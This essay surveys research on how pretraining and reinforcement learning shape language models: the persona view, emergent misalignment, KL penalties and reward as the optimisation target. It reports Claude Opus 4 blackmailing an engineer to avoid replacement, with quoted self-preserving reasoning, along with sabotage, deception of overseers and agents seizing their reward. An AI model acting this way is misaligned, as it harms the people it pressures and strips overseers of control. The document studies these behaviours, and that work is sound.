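Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and warned that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down under reinforcement learning. Later writers extended the view to finished chatbots by treating post-training as the step that selects one persona and makes it the default. Alexander describes rewards and punishments as narrowing the range of characters until the model "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant.

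nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, is concerned with how little developers specified about that character. In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist argues that most of its noticeable qualities either come from early human choices, perhaps thoughtless ones, or arise as models fill in what nobody specified. Developers are therefore writing a character whether they intend to or not. One worrying implication is that models may fill the gaps from what people write about AI, including predictions that it will turn on us. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on learned optimisation, agreed with most of the essay but doubted this part, on the grounds that post-training is strong enough to swamp whatever a base model expects of AIs. At least one experiment suggests that the expectations survive. In 2026 Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining text, and the assistant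 they ended up with after post-training behaved worse. Descriptions of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is the fullest statement of this view. It proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on an example should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. This resembles the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, because each example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is.

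Some of the evidence for this view is hard to explain as habit learned from rewarded answers. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another case, Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is the stock example in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this answer.

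Evidence from inside models also supports this view. In three models, Anthropic's *assistant axis* research found a direction of internal activity with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. The trained Assistant is near the consultants' end. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training apparently moved the models to one end of an existing range. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find features inherited from the base model easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is.

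### Narrow training that changes the whole character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an effect that the persona view explains unusually well. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. Training on insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect.

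Marks and colleagues argue that the context matters because it suggests what kind of person is writing. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but writing one for a lesson is helpful. They cite later experiments in which the broad change disappeared when researchers added an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the result to models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers scored models on 44 such questions, counting only answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical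 acts.

To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training, and narrowed 2.1 million features to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest one responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the others concern sarcasm or fiction. Adding the strongest feature to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them. Training on about 120 examples of secure code then removed almost all the misalignment, so the model had evidently kept the ability to behave well.

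In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four models with public weights. Strengthening individual features in well-behaved models caused up to 62% of answers to be misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

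*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by eroding a model's safety training. This cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The reward was just a number, so it gave the model no villain to imitate, yet the model became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. They suggest that the training activated something the model already represented. So the use of reinforcement learning is not in itself evidence against the persona view. But this grader deliberately rewarded bad answers, and most of the fine-tuning data was synthetic.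 When they trained on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks had a narrower effect, mainly more deception and sabotage of oversight.

### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's best-known test of misbehaviour by agents put a model in the position of an AI threatened with replacement. According to the company's report on Claude 4, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models, and TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic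 misalignment* (2025) reports that the company found misaligned behaviour across all the major developers' models, including those of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The people and companies in these tests were fictional.

In one version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of its reasoning. The model wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to serve that goal, that it therefore had to prevent this, and that the affair was its most effective leverage. It also wrote that using the affair this way could be considered blackmail. In this reasoning, staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one valued because it helps achieve another. Arguments about existential risk include the prediction that capable agents will reason this way.

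Critics answered that the scenario reads like a thriller in which an AI with a mission learns that it is about to be shut down and, at just the right moment, receives a compromising secret by email. Any system that is good at continuing stories can predict what happens next. On this reading, the model was continuing a familiar plot, and its behaviour is not evidence that it wishes to survive.

Anthropic's later research largely accepts this diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either directly or through training for other skills, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of chats without tools. In an unfamiliar agentic setting, the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned in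 pretraining. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved at a high rate under its own name.

They then tried to change those expectations by training a base model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for declining, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which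 the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, lowered the rate by as much. These results fit the idea that training changed the character and not just one response.

The evidence that reinforcement learning did not cause the misbehaviour is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, and that even the untreated model became better behaved. But they used only tasks that target harmlessness, which they had chosen as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when developers reward a model over long periods for completing difficult work.

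Models from other developers behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Jerusalem Post, and they often ignored explicit instructions not to cause harm. This complicates the critics' account, because if models misbehaved only when they recognised fiction, we would expect them to behave better when they thought a situation was real. One possible answer is that characters in thrillers also believe their situation is real. Another is that models that suspect a test switch to the good behaviour they have learned tests require.

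The main reply to the critics, however, is that the harm is the same whatever the model's reason for acting. Shanahan and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that someone tricked into sending real money to a bank account would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. The Next Web (2026) makes the same point about blackmail, which harms the victim just as much either way. A model that can send email can send the threat without privately wanting to survive.

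The explanation still matters for predicting when a model will make threats and for preventing them. If the behaviour depends on dramatic cues, it should be rarer in an ordinary office, and better stories should reduce it, as they did. If it came from a lasting goal of the network, changing the AI's name should make little difference. The evidence on Claude 4 favours the first explanation. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. That score is weak evidence of good character for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5.

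### What reinforcement learning would have to change

Marks and colleagues ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant would ever be surprised by what the system does. At one extreme is what they call the operating system view, in which the network has no aims of its own and runs the character much as the laws of physics run the world, so that person would never be surprised. At the other extreme is the view that the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop.

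They also describe a possibility between these two, with an example about deception. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives the user without any character being dishonest, because Bob really doesn't know. Similarly, a network could learn to pick whichever character keeps users talking, even if no character has that aim, and studying the characters would not reveal the goal.

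The simulator view would fail as an account of a system's goals only if reinforcement learning made the system pursue outcomes that its character's aims do not explain. Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without any characters, since networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random starting points, with no human games to copy. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why chatbots have turned out differently so far. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and adapting an existing character is an easier way to earn the reward than building a new kind of agent.

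Both reasons could weaken as training grows. Researchers disagree about how much post-training teaches. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Simulating characters might also stop being the easiest solution if developers trained models on work unlike anything people do, such as directly running hundreds of scattered factories. Marks and colleagues have not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement. They think it is plausible that the account will become much less useful.

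One of their experiments fits the strictest version of the view poorly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised an easy probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text rather than reply as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Either the network has acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's preferences also affect what it writes for other characters, and the experiment doesn't show which.

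Varying the character is a more direct test. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of sabotage depended on the name in the prompt, as we would expect if the behaviour belonged to a character. If a heavily trained agent worked towards the same unrequested outcome under every name and in every role, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as a simulation.

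## The view that reinforcement learning makes a different kind of system

On the simulator view, reinforcement learning (RL) mainly selects among characters that a base model can already play. Other researchers think it does more than this. In their view, RL rewards behaviour for its results, and enough RL turns a text predictor into a system that works towards outcomes, whatever character its text expresses.

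### From resemblance to results

The argument starts from the fact that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores results, so a solution that no person would have written receives the same reward as a familiar one. Because the model learns from its own attempts, the training data also change as it improves.

When agents are trained, reinforcement learning is applied to long sequences of actions. Suppose an agent takes forty steps to repair a program that fails its tests, reading files, running the code and editing a few lines. The tests give one score at the end, and if the repair worked, the update makes all forty steps more likely. One of those steps might print the value of a variable, which doesn't fix the bug but shows where it is. A model trained by imitation would learn to do this only if people did it at that point, whereas reinforcement learning teaches it because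 repairs that include the step succeed more often.

A model trained with RL is also not limited to human performance. Training a model to predict chess players' moves rewards it for matching them, including their mistakes, and not for finding a better move that nobody played. Training on wins and losses rewards moves that help the model win, whether or not a human would play them. RL therefore selects a policy for its consequences, and we should expect such a policy to be goal-directed, at least in situations like those in training.

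Each part of this argument holds only to a degree. In RLHF, the result being rewarded is someone's approval of a text, and a KL penalty restores some pressure to resemble the earlier model. A model can also learn only from attempts that it sometimes makes.

### Prediction as something a model can do

Kelsey Piper, whose argument Alexander discussed, made the case for general readers in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in 2026. Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too, with a passage about the papers of a Mrs. Taylor. A current assistant answered the question in a poem, though not a good one, and criticised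 the poem's metre when asked.

Assistants can also write deliberately improbable text on request. Piper concludes that predicting the next token is an ability these models have, and can even use in reverse, rather than a description of what they are. Piper thinks it is more accurate to describe assistants as machines that interpret text and find the response their creators would most approve of.

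Piper acknowledges that GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, but a bigger weakness of the comparison is that models learn to answer questions instead of continuing them largely through instruction tuning, which is still imitation. The comparison therefore shows that post-training matters, but not that RL makes a different kind of system. Piper's examples of agents are more relevant. Claude found and installed GPT-2 within five minutes while it was modifying a video game in another window. When the game crashed, it found a screenshot of the error, worked out the cause and fixed it.

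One of the readers who objected that assistants are still predictors added that almost all the information is in the base model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has published figures that help to assess this claim. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so we can compare how well models predict text with how well they perform after that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scores lower than o1, at 137. The o3 model has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149.

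So the best predictor in this group was not the best at solving problems. Some of the gap comes from the long reasoning that o1 and o3 write before they answer, which takes extra computation with each use. The reader may still be right about where the information is, because a model can become far more capable by learning to use facts it already knows. An index of test scores also does not measure whether a model has goals.

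### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, defend a more ambitious version in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably cannot exceed them in important fields, because new theorems and technologies are not in the existing data. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program.

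Silver and Sutton distinguish two kinds of reward. When an expert reads a cake recipe and rates it, the reward depends on the expert's prior judgement, so a model can't discover a better recipe if the expert underrates it. When someone eats the cake and reports whether it was good, the reward measures a consequence. They call this second kind of reward grounded. Their other examples include exam results, heart rate and the strength of a new material. By this distinction, ordinary RLHF still belongs to the era of human data, even though it uses reinforcement learning.

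They also want agents to learn continuously over months or years, taking steps with no immediate benefit for the sake of a distant goal. They wrote in 2025 that current systems responded immediately and could not measure or optimise the future consequences of their actions. Their essay is more a forecast and a research programme than a description of that year's chatbots. Developers have since moved some way towards what it proposes. The programming company Cursor, for example, has used RL to train a model on real customer interactions while the model was in use.

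Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, uses no human data. Sequoia Capital's investment announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes reinforcement learning without pretraining and suggests that systems trained on human data may have fundamental limitations. If that is right, language models trained with RL are a hybrid, and how closely they resemble AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, is an empirical question.

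In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) reaches part of the same conclusion without relying on reinforcement learning. A program can treat a model's output as a command, carry it out and add the result to the next prompt. Every call to the model is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole implements a policy over actions. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected an unmodified OpenAI model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

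The GeneGPT example shows that describing a system as only predicting tokens doesn't limit what it can do. A chess program could also output its moves as tokens. But GeneGPT's improvement came from its tools, and the example gives no evidence that it has goals. Lin separates competence from agency, denies that current models have unified beliefs or intentions, and describes them as simulators of discourse and task performance. RL would have to add the agency, by selecting among policies according to their results.

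### How much training is now reinforcement learning

Developers publish little about how they divide compute between pretraining and post-training. The clearest public figure comes from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and post-training used more compute than pretraining had. By comparison, DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as much compute as its pretraining. Composer is a specialised coding model, though, so its proportions may not hold for general assistants.

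The evidence for OpenAI is only indirect. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the company used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from post-training and RL. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit this account.

Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, but it has not broken down that total. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the total includes RL. Because the statement covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more.

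RL's share of training operations also differs from its share of the cost. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its spending estimates that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of the hardware's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%, because much of the time in RL goes to generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell in November 2026, Lambert said that complete post-training at the frontier was becoming as inaccessible to outside researchers as pretraining had been in early 2023.

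RL can use a large share of training compute without accounting for a large share of what the model learns. Pretraining supplies a target at every token, while RLVR may supply one score for an answer thousands of tokens long. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, describes a massive shift from pretraining to RL but considers RL a very inefficient use of compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* summarises one of Ord's estimates, that it would take about 10,000 times as much RL to match the benefit of letting a model write 100 times as much per answer. Epoch AI replies that there is little public data on RL scaling, a limitation that also affects any estimate of RL's share of compute.

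Policy could shift the balance further from pretraining towards reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree to limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan objects that such a limit would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

### Why a KL penalty may not keep an agent familiar

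If RL moves a model away from human behaviour, the KL penalty is the obvious way to limit the change. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty may fail once the agent is capable enough, because it compares the agent with a predictive model of people rather than with people themselves.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but a predictor trained on a limited number of examples gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that always takes the action has an infinite KL divergence from the people, but its divergence from the predictor is only the natural logarithm of 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

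The theorem shows that an ideal predictor has to leave gaps of this kind whenever something unprecedented happens. Picture the predictor as weighing every possible hypothesis about how people act. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and each extra bit of length halves its initial weight. Take any program that fits the record so far. A second program behaves identically until a certain event occurs, and from then on searches for actions that earn a high reward. If the event has never occurred, the record fits both equally well, so the second program loses weight only for its extra length:

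Δ = K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The target is a number combining the reward level to beat with the probability the predictor gave to everything so far. The constant d, which Cohen and colleagues say is small, accounts for the search code.

After the event, the predictor must therefore give at least about 2^−Δ of its weight to the possibility that people will now maximise reward. An agent that maximises reward then has a total KL divergence from the predictor of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. For illustration, if Δ were 20, the minimum weight would be about one in a million and the maximum total divergence about 14 nats.

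This bound does not depend on how well the people behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, so that the next one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description's length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life.

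The theorem assumes a predictor that considers every program, which nobody could build. It also limits the KL divergence over the agent's whole lifetime, and it proves that a high-reward policy exists within that limit, not that training would find it. Disaster would also require a reward so flawed that nearly maximising it is bad for people, and an agent clever enough to see how to do so. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward and stops humans from interfering. They defend the ideal predictor as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and warn that the same problems may appear in real predictors as they improve.

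Their experiment tests part of this with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, because an ordinary penalty per token was either too weak to restrain the agent or too strong to let it learn anything.

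With a total divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 each time. Short, empty turns left room for many such rewards, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. Further silence was then easy to predict, so it used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent achieved this less reliably. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a low average divergence per token does not ensure that the agent will avoid this behaviour.

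A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that proportion of real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. But silence is a harmless failure, and the experiment did not test an important step in the argument, that high-reward strategies are easy to predict because they have short descriptions. The experiment shows that RL can amplify a simple behaviour to which the predictor assigns a low probability but which the demonstrators would show even more rarely.

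*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that if the measured reward correlates with the true one under the base policy, optimising it with a large enough regularisation penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. This is compatible with the result from Cohen and colleagues, who also find that a tight enough limit would work. They worry that the limit would have to be very tight, and that more data would barely relax it.

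They propose a different base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-credible hypothesis assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that the policy asks a person for help. An action that the demonstrators might never take therefore stays unlikely. They acknowledge that this policy might also rule out some superhuman performance, and nobody knew how to build a practical version.

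### Reweighting, filtering and one-step choices

Sceptics of this view can appeal to the Bayesian reading, on which RL with a KL penalty only updates the base model's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues point out that one could approximate the updated model without more training, by sampling from the base model and discarding unacceptable drafts. If filtering the base model's drafts gives the same outputs, it seems odd to say that RL has created a new kind of system.

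A filter can still optimise strongly. If someone draws a million business plans from a base model and keeps the most profitable, the whole system selects for profit, even though the base model does not pursue profit. The Bayesian reading establishes that the alternatives come from the base model, but the selected ones may not be typical of it.

Recent theory supports the reading as a description of where training ends up. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, RL with a KL penalty converges on the reweighted base model for every training prompt. But the reweighting can be drastic. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, a model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would end up succeeding 96% of the time. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, questioned why web text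 should have any special authority and called staying close to it a hack.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe common algorithms without the terminology of reinforcement learning. The algorithms sample answers from the model, label them right or wrong, and apply an ordinary supervised update to those answers, with weights that depend on the labels. They show that each choice of weights amounts to maximising some increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. The function is p itself for REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, close to log p for training only on correct samples, and close to 2 arcsin √p for GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek R1.

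The functions differ in how much they emphasise hard questions. If a model gets one question right 1% of the time and another half the time, REINFORCE gives a small increase in p the same weight on both questions. GRPO gives it about 5 times as much weight on the harder question, and the logarithm gives it 50 times as much. With a flexible enough model, all the functions have the same optimum, where the total probability of correct answers is 1.

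This makes reinforcement learning less mysterious, but it still supports the first step of the argument, because the objective is based on a judgement of the result, not on resemblance to human text.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, object to the idea that models learn to act over time. They identify two assumptions in the usual setup: the state of the world is just the tokens written so far, and the final reward is divided evenly among all the tokens. Under these assumptions, only the model's own tokens change the state while it answers, and the whole answer is a single choice, like pulling one lever on a slot machine with an enormous number of levers. Theorists call this a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context.

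Samineni and colleagues argue that GRPO then reduces to a form of repeated supervised fine-tuning, in which the model raises the probability of its correct answers and lowers that of its wrong ones. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Qwen3-8B scored 92.1% after GRPO and 91.5% after this simpler method. The gap was wider on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where a smaller Qwen model scored 71% after GRPO and 66% after the simpler method. All their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

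They also dispute the popular view that answers getting longer during training is a sign that RL teaches models to think. If the algorithm divides a fixed penalty for a wrong answer among the answer's tokens, each token in a 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token answer. Training therefore favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones. In their tests, wrong answers eventually became substantially longer, while correct ones became only slightly longer.

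Samineni and colleagues argue against calling the method RL, but they still attribute its value to exploration by the model and filtering by outcome. This filtering is selection by results, which is what people who worry about optimisers have in mind.

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that RL and supervised post-training change the structure of a model's parameters in nearly the same way, and infers that the two are effectively equivalent. That inference seems too strong, because training on helpful advice and training on harmful advice might well produce similar structural changes too, and the resulting models would behave very differently.

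### What changes when agents use tools

Most of these deflationary arguments concern a model that reads one prompt and writes one answer. When an agent runs a command, text it did not write enters its context, and files change on disk that it may not look at again until later. For such an agent, the first assumption in "RL in Name Only?" no longer holds, nor does Korbak and colleagues' remark that language models have no notion of state.

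The second assumption can still hold, since a developer can divide one final score evenly over a long session. The useless steps in a successful session then get as much credit as the decisive ones. Over many sessions, however, useful steps earn more credit on average. Suppose an agent reads the error log first in half its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. If the algorithm subtracts the average success rate of 50% from each score, reading the log earns an average credit of +0.1 and skipping it earns −0.1. Dividing the score evenly makes learning slower and noisier, but training still reinforces actions for their later effects.

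The result of Davis and Recht applies almost unchanged to a whole session in which the model makes choices and an environment responds. The probability of the session is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's responses. Only the probabilities of the choices depend on the model's parameters, so the same update raises some function of the probability that the session ends in success.

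The Bayesian reading needs more revision, because a policy can reweight its own actions but not the environment's responses. The optimal policy multiplies each action's old probability by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results, where Q is the expected reward after that action minus the expected KL penalties still to come. Suppose the base model reads the log first 10% of the time, reading it leads to success 90% of the time, skipping it leads to success 30% of the time, and no further choices follow. With β = 0.2, the trained agent reads the log first 69% of the time. The base model still supplies the starting probabilities, but the evidence that updates them now concerns the consequences of actions in the world.

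As with single answers, the formula does not determine whether the agent estimates what each action will lead to or has only learned the habit of reading the log whenever a test fails.

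## The view that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal

Even if reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model goal-directed, the goal need not be the reward. A model rewarded for repairing programs might learn the goal of producing working programs, the goal of passing tests, or no goal at all, and score equally well whichever it learned. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this position well known in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Turner had done a PhD on the theory of RL and used to believe the opposite.

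### Reward as a multiplier

Once a grader has scored several of the model's answers to a prompt, the policy gradient update changes the model's parameters by the average, over those answers, of

η × A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

The last factor is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises that answer's log-probability fastest. The learning rate η scales every step. The advantage, A, is the weight on each answer in the supervised update that Davis and Recht describe. It is commonly the answer's reward minus the average reward of all the answers to that prompt. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

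Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of a correct answer. Two of ten sampled answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.2, so right answers have an advantage of 0.8 and wrong ones −0.2. The gradients of the answers' log-probabilities with respect to this parameter are also 0.8 and −0.2. Multiplying each answer's advantage by its gradient and averaging over the ten answers gives 0.16. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds 0.16 to the log-odds, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to about 23%.

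Reward enters this calculation only through the multiplier A. The network does not receive it as an input, and the training program can discard it after the update. A network may still learn to represent the reward if that helps it act well, but the update does not require it to.

The rewards don't have to measure how good the answers are. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the advantages unchanged. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in this example turns 0.8 into 2. Turner concludes that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening and weakening computations than as a statement of what the trained model values.

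### Why training on reward need not produce a desire for it

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A trainer might reward a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish while it works, and the update after each reward strengthens the computations that led it to pick the rubbish up.

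Later the robot learns how its training works and could press the button itself. It can predict that pressing the button would make it do so more often in future. If it has come to want rubbish put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because otherwise it would end up pressing the button instead of collecting rubbish.

Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest possible reward, but they assume an agent that tries every action in every situation. A person who learned this way would have to try cocaine, for example, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

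A more common argument is that training selects agents for high reward and will therefore produce agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward for reaching a goal that is the only red object in its training, training also selects for reaching red objects.

### The analogy with evolution

Turner also uses the comparison with evolution that Hubinger and colleagues offered. Evolutionary psychologists summarise the idea as organisms executing adaptations, not maximising fitness. For example, people feel hunger because of natural selection, but a hungry person wants to eat, not to have descendants. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the example of hunger.

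The analogy with evolution shows that selection need not produce a desire for what it selects, but it is much weaker evidence of what RL will produce. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, who also worked on KL penalties, replies that evolution is slow and is still acting on humans. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would be keen to donate to a sperm bank. Few people are, but sperm banks are too recent for selection to have had much effect.

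Cohen adds that evolution can test a trait only in real lives, while an RL algorithm with a learned model of the world can also train on imagined situations. It could prepare a policy for the equivalent of a sperm bank before one existed. The basic update above lacks this advantage because it learns only from attempts the model has made, though developers can deliberately write unusual training tasks.

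A more important difference for language models is that they have already read about rewards and graders when their RL begins. Human drives formed long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not strengthen thoughts about it.

### Agents that plan for reward

Turner limited the argument to model-free methods, which adjust a policy directly from results. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to. If its predictions include reward, it can compare plans by their predicted total,

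r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

and choose the plan with the highest. Such an agent is reward-seeking by construction. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a planning agent, which would take control of its own reward if it could. But Turner doubts that AIXI resembles anything people will actually train.

Critics reply that a system resorts to model-free learning when it cannot plan. People plan their important decisions, and we should expect capable AI to do so too. Yet most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a life of the best possible experiences. Their refusal is consistent with both views. Turner would say that they value the things that used to bring them reward, such as their families. A critic can answer that they do pursue reward, but badly, because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that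 it outweighs everything else.

A system can also plan without considering the reward signal. AlphaZero looks ahead when it plays chess, but it predicts who will win and has no representation of the computer that records the result.

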